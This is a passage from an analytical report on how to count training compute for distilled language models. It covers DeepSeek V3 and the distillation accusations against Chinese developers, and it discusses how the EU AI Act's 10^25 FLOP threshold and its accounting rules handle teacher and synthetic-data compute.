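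DistilBERT also benefited from BERT's training because Hugging Face copied the parameters of every second BERT layer into the student before training it further. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the GLUE average by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points lost by removing the distillation loss. The 720 chip-hours exclude the compute used to train the copied layers.

### Three ways to count

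A developer can count the student's training alone, add the work of producing the teacher's outputs, or also add the teacher's training:

student's training = 6 × N_S × D_S

teacher's outputs = 2 × N_T × D_S

teacher's training = 6 × N_T × D_T / k

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they are trained on, and k is the number of students that share the teacher. The second term has a factor of two because the teacher makes only a forward pass, whether it generates a token or scores an existing one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) uses the same three terms but counts operations more exactly for small models. In some methods the student also generates text during training, and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds 2 × N_S for each generated token.

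The table applies the formulas to the 8-billion-parameter student and the 400-billion-parameter teacher, which itself trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| What the count includes | Compute added | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8×10^22 FLOP | 4.8×10^22 FLOP | 1 |
| Also the teacher's outputs | 8×10^23 FLOP | 8.5×10^23 FLOP | 18 |
| Also a hundredth of the teacher's training | 3.6×10^23 FLOP | 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 25 |
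| Also all of the teacher's training, instead of a hundredth | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | 3.7×10^25 FLOP | 770 |

The student's own training is about 200 times below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the full total is 3.7 times above it.

The shared total depends on the rule chosen for dividing up the teacher's training compute. Dividing it equally among 100 students gives each of them 3.6×10^23 FLOP. Dividing it in proportion to tokens generated can give much less. If the teacher generates 10^15 tokens over its working life, mostly for paying customers, the student's trillion tokens are a thousandth of the total, and its share is 3.6×10^22 FLOP, which is less than the student's own training compute. The teacher's owner can't know the final number of students or tokens until the teacher goes out of use.

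A published saving can also be misleading if it leaves out the training the student had before distillation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training an ordinary one. The ordinary model is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7×10^24 FLOP to train. The distilled one is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its R1 model. The paper estimates that these answers totaled 600 million tokens, and that generating them took 8.2×10^20 FLOP and training the student on them took 2.9×10^19 FLOP.

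DeepSeek could distill R1 into Qwen3-8B only because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B. The distilled model therefore took the full 1.7×10^24 FLOP used to train Qwen3-8B, plus about 0.05% for distillation. The estimate of the teacher's compute is too high because it counts all 685 billion of R1's parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion for each token. The estimate of 750 tokens per answer may be too low for long chains of reasoning. Neither correction would make the added compute more than a small fraction of Qwen3-8B's.

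Distillation still improved performance a lot for little extra compute. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10% and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 50.4%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 22.5%, though it used nearly nine times as much compute as the distilled model's original training and distillation combined. Longer answers probably account for part of the gain, since models distilled from R1 learn to reason at length and the other two models don't. But if a regulator's reference capability is contest mathematics, a developer with access to R1 can clearly reach it with less training.

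### Experiments that count the teacher's outputs

A teacher has to save a certain amount of data before it saves any compute. Suppose ordinary training needs s times as many tokens as distillation to produce an equally good student. The two methods then use equal compute, counting the teacher's outputs, when:

s = 1 + N_T / (3 × N_S)

A teacher the same size as the student adds a third to the compute for each token, so distillation has to cut the tokens needed by a factor of 1.33 to break even. In the worked example, the teacher is 50 times larger than the student, so the break-even factor is about 18.

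Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation matched the performance of ordinary training with roughly a third of the data. By the formula, distillation would then use no more compute than ordinary training with a teacher up to six times the student's size. They also measured compute directly by training small language models on a collection of books. They used three teachers, one the same size as the student and two larger, and counted the student's training and the teacher's forward passes, but not the teacher's training. Ordinary training was more efficient in two of the three pairings. Larger teachers produced better students, but their forward passes used more compute.

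Earlier results were also mixed. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2022), distillation sped up the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by up to 1.96×, but may not have helped BERT. Using a teacher made each training step about 30% longer for ResNet-50 and 60% longer for BERT, so distillation had to make up for twice the relative slowdown with BERT before it saved any time.

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measured electricity use. Student models of three sizes from the OLMo 2 family were fine-tuned on instructions, mathematics and code, using a single H100. Some were trained on the original answers in each dataset, some to match the probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and some on answers the teacher wrote. Quality here is a student's average score on five tests as a fraction of the teacher's score.

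| Student's size | Original answers | Teacher's probabilities | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh, quality 0.69 | 16.9 kWh, quality 0.70 | 16.7 kWh, quality 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, quality 0.90 | 28.4 kWh, quality 0.78 | 28.3 kWh, quality 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, quality 0.99 | 42.5 kWh, quality 0.82 | 40.7 kWh, quality 0.85 |

For the smallest student, distillation used 2.4 times as much energy as training without it, for a slight gain in quality. The two larger students did worse with distillation and used more energy. The teacher's compute added 6 to 10 kWh at every student size, so sharing its outputs among ten students would remove most of the extra energy but wouldn't recover the larger students' lost quality.

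The comparison is imperfect because the "original" answers were partly distilled too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in the mathematics dataset, for instance. Lambert and Luccioni replaced them with answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, so they may have swapped a stronger teacher for a weaker one, and their totals for the ordinary students do not include the energy R1 used. The ratio of 2.4 also compares energy, not FLOP. If both models processed each token once, the formula would put the smallest student's total compute at nearly 12 times that of its own training. The measured energy includes testing the finished models, and a chip running small jobs can draw a lot of power while doing few operations.

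*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods in FLOP. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour the correct ones. In OPD, or on-policy distillation, the student also writes the answers, but a teacher then scores every token. In theory, the student should learn more from each answer this way, especially on problems it almost never solves.

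GRPO uses 10 × N_S operations per token written: two per parameter to write the token, two to recompute its probability and six to update the model. OPD adds 2 × N_T operations for the teacher. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, OPD therefore uses almost five times as much compute per token as GRPO.

With the same settings for both methods, reinforcement learning generally gave higher accuracy than distillation for the same compute. On a programming test, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% after 6×10^17 FLOP of reinforcement learning. When distilled from the 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 28.7% after about 7×10^19 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. For this pair, the teacher's extra passes explain only a factor of 2.6. During distillation, the student also learned less from each token and wrote increasingly long answers. Changing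 the learning rate, the student's size or its earlier training did not make distillation the better method.

Distillation did better in some cases. It came out ahead on mathematics when the student wrote one answer to each problem instead of eight, though it still did worse on programming and on mixtures of subjects. In some runs it also briefly matched reinforcement learning's early results with less compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that distillation improved students quickly and then stalled or declined, while reinforcement learning improved them more slowly but for longer. The measured saving may therefore depend on how high the target is. A regulator who tested only an easy target could find that a teacher saves compute, then wrongly apply that saving to a harder one.

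These studies are too small and cover too many different stages of training to give a general estimate of the compute distillation requires. They do suggest that using a teacher doesn't automatically save compute once the compute for generating its outputs is counted. The large savings in published figures mostly come from leaving that compute out or dividing it among many students.

### Teachers that a developer trains itself

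Busbridge and colleagues ran the broadest test of distillation with the teacher's training compute counted. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They then fitted a scaling law that predicts a student's loss from its size, its training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size affected the student's loss only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher did not always produce a better student, because a much stronger model can be too hard for a student to imitate.

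Busbridge and colleagues then used the law to find the best student of a given size for each compute budget. If the teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain budget, which was higher for larger students. Above that budget, ordinary training caught up. If the budget also had to cover the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. They think this should be expected, since otherwise training indirectly through a second model would beat training directly on the goal.

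Their result holds for a single student and for loss on ordinary text. It doesn't cover abilities that a teacher gained through reinforcement learning, or a developer who wants a whole family of models. Such a developer can use one large teacher to help train several students, which may take less total compute than training each student separately.

Liu and colleagues found a case in which distillation saves compute even when the developer trains its own teachers. They first trained a copy of the student on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled that copy back into the original student. The student matched the copy's accuracy with a fiftieth of the compute used for reinforcement learning. By itself this saving is useless, because the developer already has the trained copy and has already used the compute to train it.

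The method saves compute when the developer wants one model with several skills. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single student. The distillation added 5.2% to the compute used to train the two specialists. In total, the two stages used 42% less compute than reinforcement learning on both subjects at once needed to reach the same performance, a saving of about 1.7×. With four subjects, the distillation added 8.0%. DeepSeek used a similar recipe for V3.2-Exp, with five specialists.

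The 42% saving leaves out the student's original training, which is the same for both methods, so the saving on the whole model would be smaller. But it counts all the compute for the teachers, which are copies of the student. A developer with no access to anyone else's model could make the same saving, so the estimate of the compute needed for independent reproduction should reflect it.

A developer can also train its own teachers, using more compute so that it needs less data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions, which were better than those of any one model. They then distilled the group into a single model of the same size, which kept 83% of the improvement. Counting only the final model's training would leave out the compute used to train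 the other eight. The developer used that compute itself, so even the assisted reproduction cost should include it.

### Where the independent cost lies

Counting only the student's training compute usually underestimates the compute needed to reach the same capability independently. Without the teacher, a developer would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on more tokens or train a larger model. An inefficient student could be an exception, if its training used more compute than a skilled developer would need without a teacher. This is unlikely for the models that set records for low compute, which determine measured rates.

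Counting all of the teacher's training compute usually gives an estimate that is much too high. The 400-billion-parameter teacher can do many things that the student can't, and a developer who wanted only the student's capability would have no reason to build it. Busbridge and colleagues found that, even for a developer who uses distillation, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student when the teacher's training compute is counted. The full total is still an upper bound if the teacher learned without help from other models, because training the teacher and then the student is one way to reach the capability independently.

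For the worked example, this leaves a range from 4.8×10^22 to 3.7×10^25 FLOP. If Lanzillotta and colleagues' threefold reduction in data applied to this student, the same model would need three trillion tokens without a teacher, or 1.4×10^23 FLOP. That is three times the compute of the student's own training and a sixth of the total that includes the teacher's outputs. The threefold figure comes from much smaller models with limited data, so it is only an illustration. But it shows that adding the compute for the teacher's outputs doesn't give the compute needed without a teacher either, because training without one may take less than the distillation did.

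The same uncertainty affects the rates from benchmark matching. On the trend line, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell 8.6× a year, to 1.4×10^23 FLOP in July 2025. If the models at the end of the line would have needed three times as much compute without teachers, the compute needed without teachers fell about 5.4× a year. If they would have needed 18 times as much, it fell 2.5× a year. Correcting threefold for distillation and another threefold for benchmark training would give 3.3× a year. The two corrections overlap, though, because training on model-written problems that resemble a test is both distillation and benchmark training.

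The direct way to measure the compute needed without a teacher would be to train the same student twice, once with the teacher and once on text from before strong chatbots, and continue the second run until it performs as well as the first. At Heim and Koessler's price, the 1.4×10^23 FLOP in the illustration would cost about $100,000. Small experiments of this kind exist, but nobody seems to have published one for a model that matches GPT-4.

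### Whether to leave distilled models out

A regulator who estimates the yearly fall in compute has to decide whether to include distilled models in the data. The case for excluding them is that their low compute depends on a teacher that someone else trained. Their compute therefore doesn't indicate how much the first developer to reach a capability will need. It may not indicate what a later follower will need either, because the teacher's owner can close accounts, hide the model's reasoning and token probabilities, or decide not to release it. The dispute over whether DeepSeek learned from American models is about this kind of access. If governments stopped the training of stronger models, as Barnett proposes, better teachers would also stop appearing, and part of the yearly fall in compute would stop.

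The argument for keeping distilled models is that developers will use teachers, and learning from a teacher doesn't make a dangerous model less dangerous. If a threshold is based on training without a teacher, anyone with a good teacher can train below it and still reach the reference capability. Some teachers also can't be withdrawn. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, which scores above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and keep using it whatever OpenAI decides later. The same is true of datasets that models have already generated.

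Excluding distilled models would also depend on developers disclosing that they used a teacher. If a developer didn't disclose this, its model would stay in the data and look like an algorithmic advance. Ho's team ran into this problem with the capability index.

The choice should depend on whether developers can still get a teacher with the reference capability. Developers can already get a teacher as capable as GPT-4, and no owner can now prevent this, so a threshold tied to GPT-4 should follow the compute needed with a teacher's help and keep distilled models in the data. If only one or two unreleased models have the capability, their owners can still withhold access, and the compute needed without a teacher is the better starting point. That figure is no longer safe to use once someone releases a comparable model for download or outputs from such a model spread widely, and the regulator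 may have little warning of either.

The rate also has to match what the law counts. If the law counts only the student's training compute, the threshold should fall as that compute falls. If it also counts the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs, distilled students have much higher totals, and the same threshold would cover more of them. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the compute of a teacher that supplies probabilities during training, but not the compute used to write synthetic text that other developers could reuse. Under that rule, the student in the worked example would count as 8.5×10^23 FLOP if the teacher supplied probabilities for its trillion tokens and 4.8×10^22 FLOP if the teacher wrote them, which would give a developer near the threshold a reason to choose synthetic text.

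Counting the teacher's outputs in every case would close that gap but would be hard to enforce. A developer that buys text from a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, so it can't calculate the second term of the formula. But it does know how many tokens it bought and from whom. A regulator could require it to report this and ask the teacher's owner for the compute per token, if the owner is within the regulator's jurisdiction.

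## DeepSeek and the developers who follow the frontier

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and American share prices fell sharply. US security agencies now call the cost figure misleading, because they believe DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of American models. If they are right, V3 was an assisted reproduction, and a developer without access to those outputs would have needed more compute.

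### The V3 training run

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company puts the training text at 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual shortcut gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and reported the chip time for each stage of training.

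| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Performing 3.3×10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours requires each chip to average about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large run.

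GPT-4 was trained 21 months earlier with an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, 6.4 times as much as V3. The compute needed for GPT-4's capability therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. The true rate is probably higher because V3 is better than GPT-4. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 also lies well above the trend line for GPT-4's score, so matching GPT-4 didn't require as much compute as V3 used.

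Llama 3.1 405B is a closer comparison. Meta released it five months before V3 and trained it with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times V3's compute. In DeepSeek's tests of both models before post-training, V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU against Llama's 84.4%, and 61.6% against 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But Llama was slightly better at predicting general text, with a loss of 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which may explain why V3 led on the tests but not on loss. Either way, V3 came close to Llama's level with less than a tenth of the compute.

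DeepSeek acknowledges that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, algorithms and data, so a newcomer with that sum could not have built V3. Training compute figures normally exclude such experiments too, so the omission matters less to a regulator who counts FLOP.

The total probably also leaves out the training of a teacher model, an internal version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning. The 5,000 chip-hours seem too few to cover both the fine-tuning and that model's training. Because DeepSeek trained the model itself, this compute belongs even in the assisted cost. The amount was probably small. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1 at $300,000, which can only cover the step from V3's base model to R1. At $2 an hour, that is 150,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's total.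 The estimate that Erben and colleagues cite for R1's post-training, 20% of its compute, looks high by comparison.

### What DeepSeek discloses about its data

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately added synthetic data. They noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that V3 may have gained knowledge from those answers. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' outputs.

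Outsiders can't check the training text. The strongest public support for DeepSeek's account is R1-Zero, which the company trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers to imitate. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. It beat R1 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 75.8% to 71.5%. It did far worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model produces answers people would like, winning 24.7% of comparisons while R1 won 87.6%.

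A follower with a good base model can reach a high level in contest mathematics without a teacher's worked solutions. That matters because reasoning is the ability DeepSeek's accusers most often say it took. But the result doesn't rule out that the base model itself learned from a chatbot's output. Guo and colleagues write that V3's training text contained a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and a chatbot may have written some of it.

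### Accusations and replies

OpenAI took its complaint to Congress in February 2026. In a memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). The memo concerned training for R1's successor, so it is weak evidence about V3.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic matched network addresses, payment methods and request data, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. The report describes prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind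 a finished answer, which would be useful training data.

This is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected outputs, but it doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic asserts that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurement. It also competes with these companies and supports limits on their access to chips.

The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the true cost of the data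 the company took from American models.

The agencies' list of teachers for V3 and R1 does not fit the original releases. At least eight of the twelve models on it, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after January 2025, when both V3 and R1 were already public. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give for the campaign. DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, and the agencies may mean those. For the V3 of December 2024, the only possible teachers on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps their smaller variants, and the agencies give no quantities for any of them.

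China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. In one reported example, from Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a foreign ministry spokeswoman who had not read the reports attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

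Chinese officials had taken a similar position in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes meetings in Chengdu in July where the officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but none of the three sources gave figures.

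Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which are firmer evidence because the researchers describe their own work. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Nobody disputes, then, that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models. But in both cases the Qwen models had already completed their main training, which took nearly 8×10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, and neither case shows how much compute the American outputs saved.

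### How far a teacher can carry a follower

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by learning from their models. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

The evidence for this is patchy, as the essay acknowledges. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the apparent saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, so the result on a single test is a poor guide to the general saving. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation in that case. The student model's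 size also limits its performance. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and scores 71.5% on GPQA, while its 32-billion-parameter student scores 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student only 33.8%.

If V3 would have needed three times as much compute without help from a teacher model, it would have taken about 10^25 FLOP to train independently, and the decline in compute from GPT-4 to V3 would be 1.5× a year instead of 2.8×. That correction is probably too large, because DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use a teacher in the main training, which took 96% of the chip-hours.

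Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, doubts that distillation is decisive even for the companies that use it most. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to meaningfully improve their post-training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

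Lambert may be too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's exchanges. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that he assumes, DeepSeek would have received 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and distilling R1 into the Qwen models took only about 4 billion by Epoch AI's count. Still, DeepSeek used part of its traffic to grade answers and rewrite politically sensitive ones, and a new flagship model has more to learn than a small student model.

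His main argument is that a follower still needs the compute for a long reinforcement learning stage, even if a teacher model supplies good examples to start from. Most of that compute goes into writing answers to practice problems, and the student model has to write them itself. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He finds it most useful when a developer enters a new subject, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

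Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI, however, allege that Moonshot took significant Fable 5 data to train K3. Lambert is reasoning from release dates, while the agencies may have unpublished evidence, and there isn't enough public information to tell who is right.

Counting the teacher's outputs would not change the totals much. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if Claude used 400 billion parameters per token, like the teacher in the earlier worked example, generating 400 billion tokens would take 3.2×10^23 FLOP, a tenth of V3's training compute. The follower may save more compute than that. Lambert describes paid access to a strong model as a shortcut to more compute for companies that can't get enough chips.

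The follower may also have matched less of the leader's capability than benchmarks suggest. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by ASIS International, warned that distilled products can appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

### Help that leaves no record

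Followers learn a good deal from published research, without querying a rival's model. V3's transformer design and mixture-of-experts layers both build on published work, and DeepSeek has published its own methods. Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models in just six months.

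Knowing that a capability is possible also helps developers reproduce it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. An earlier example is RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 does. A small academic team built it in about seven months, while the details of AlphaFold 2 were still unpublished. Epoch AI estimates that the team used 1.4×10^21 FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's compute, but RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring 80.3% on a standard measure compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

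Neither kind of help makes a run less independent, because neither uses another model's outputs. A developer in 2026 knows what was published by 2026, and a threshold has to allow for that. Much of the benefit is also in experiments the follower can skip, and training compute doesn't include experiments anyway. Followers still need to run experiments of their own, and MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, use more compute on them than on final training runs.

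Chatbot text on the web is harder to classify, because any developer who collects pages written since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gets some unintentionally. The amount could matter. If a thousandth of V3's training text came from chatbots, that would be about 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because scattered forum answers are much less useful for training than selected solutions to hard problems. Meta's training text for Llama 3.1 also included material from after 2022, which suggests that chatbot pages explain little of V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama.

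### Looking for the independent cost

A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would avoid the problem. Cerebras came close to this in 2023 by training models on the Pile, a text dataset assembled in 2020, but the largest probably fell short of GPT-3. Patel and Han measured a twelvefold saving from newer text, but that figure combines the effect of better page selection with whatever chatbots contributed.

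Training DeepSeek's V3 took 180,000 chip-hours, or $360,000, per trillion tokens, which suggests what a direct test would cost at a useful size. Two runs of a trillion tokens each, one on pages collected before November 2022 and one on later pages chosen by the same rules, would show how much the newer text helps. The difference would still include the effect of new human writing, so a third run would have to leave out pages that look machine-written, which are hard to detect reliably.

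Training runs with fully documented data could also help estimate the cost of training a model without relying on other models. Olmo 3 is one such run, but its documentation mostly shows that it relied on other models. According to Interconnects, its developers spent millions of chip-hours on synthetic data, similar to the 2.8 million in V3's whole budget, though on different chips. Because the recipe is open, someone else can remove the model-written text and train again. Thinking Machines reportedly pre-trained Inkling without a teacher model, and DeepSeek did R1-Zero's reinforcement learning without one. Each example covers only one stage of training, so neither gives the independent cost of a complete model.

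Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese companies bought it through resellers, so they don't provide a natural experiment in how developers fare without a teacher. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Even if Anthropic blocked the companies completely, they would still have other teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the downloadable gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled.

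## The European Union's 10^25 threshold

By the usual count, DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. V3 is still better than GPT-4, which took about twice the threshold. The Act requires the European Commission to keep the threshold up to date and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to change it. But the Act ties the threshold to the most advanced models of the day, so the Commission does not have to lower it just because matching GPT-4 takes less compute.

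### The presumption and its update clause

The extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The company that puts the model on the European market, called its provider, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

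The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may know this before training begins. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

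Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The article sets no date, formula or test of necessity. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the 10^25 threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets the leading developers afford larger training runs.

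In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the level of capabilities that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. On this reading, the Act has no permanent reference model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What counts as training compute

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The annex to the guidelines turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

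| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including outputs the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
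| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluating the model | No |

The rules count the compute for discarded outputs but not for discarded runs. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to choose the best. The compute for an abandoned trial run does not count, because the run helped only through what people learned from it.

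These rules can greatly change the compute total for a distilled model. In the earlier example, an 8-billion-parameter student is trained on a trillion tokens from a 400-billion-parameter teacher. If the text is private and unfiltered, the legal total is 8.5×10^23 FLOP. If the developer keeps one answer in ten, the total rises to about 8×10^24, and if it keeps one in thirteen, the student crosses the threshold. If the developer publishes the text, the total drops to 4.8×10^22, because the exemption for public data appears to cover a developer's own data too. Publishing the text could therefore cut the same student's legal total by a factor of 200.

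Public databases usually give a lower figure. Epoch AI's estimates, for example, mostly cover the main training run. The difference is small for many models. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5×10^23 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute. The preference training that turned the same base model into Tülu 405B, an open chatbot, took about 5×10^20 FLOP.

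Reinforcement learning can widen the gap, because the model generates much of its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, is an extreme case. It used 5.4×10^13 operations to choose each move in practice games and 10^11 to train on that move, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The gap is smaller for language models. With GRPO, the usual formula covers six of the ten operations per parameter, so it misses 40% of the compute in that stage. If newer models use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, the legal figure for a fixed capability will fall more slowly than the database figure, and lowering the threshold at the database rate would make it too low.

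### Whether synthetic data can be traced

Developers can object, as Erben and colleagues argue in detail, that nobody can trace the compute behind synthetic data to the text that ends up in training. One developer may generate 10 answers for each one it keeps and another 100, so the same amount of text can represent very different amounts of compute. Developers also store synthetic data and reuse it for later models. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. For these reasons, Erben and colleagues would leave reusable synthetic data out of the compute count altogether, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

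Under the Commission's rule, a developer that filters generated answers can calculate the compute without matching it to each answer it keeps. It needs only the total number of tokens generated and the generating model's active parameters, and a company that runs its own generator can take both from its records. If several models reuse the answers, each presumably has to count all of the compute, since the guidelines provide no way to divide it. The compute behind UltraFeedback doesn't count because the dataset is public.

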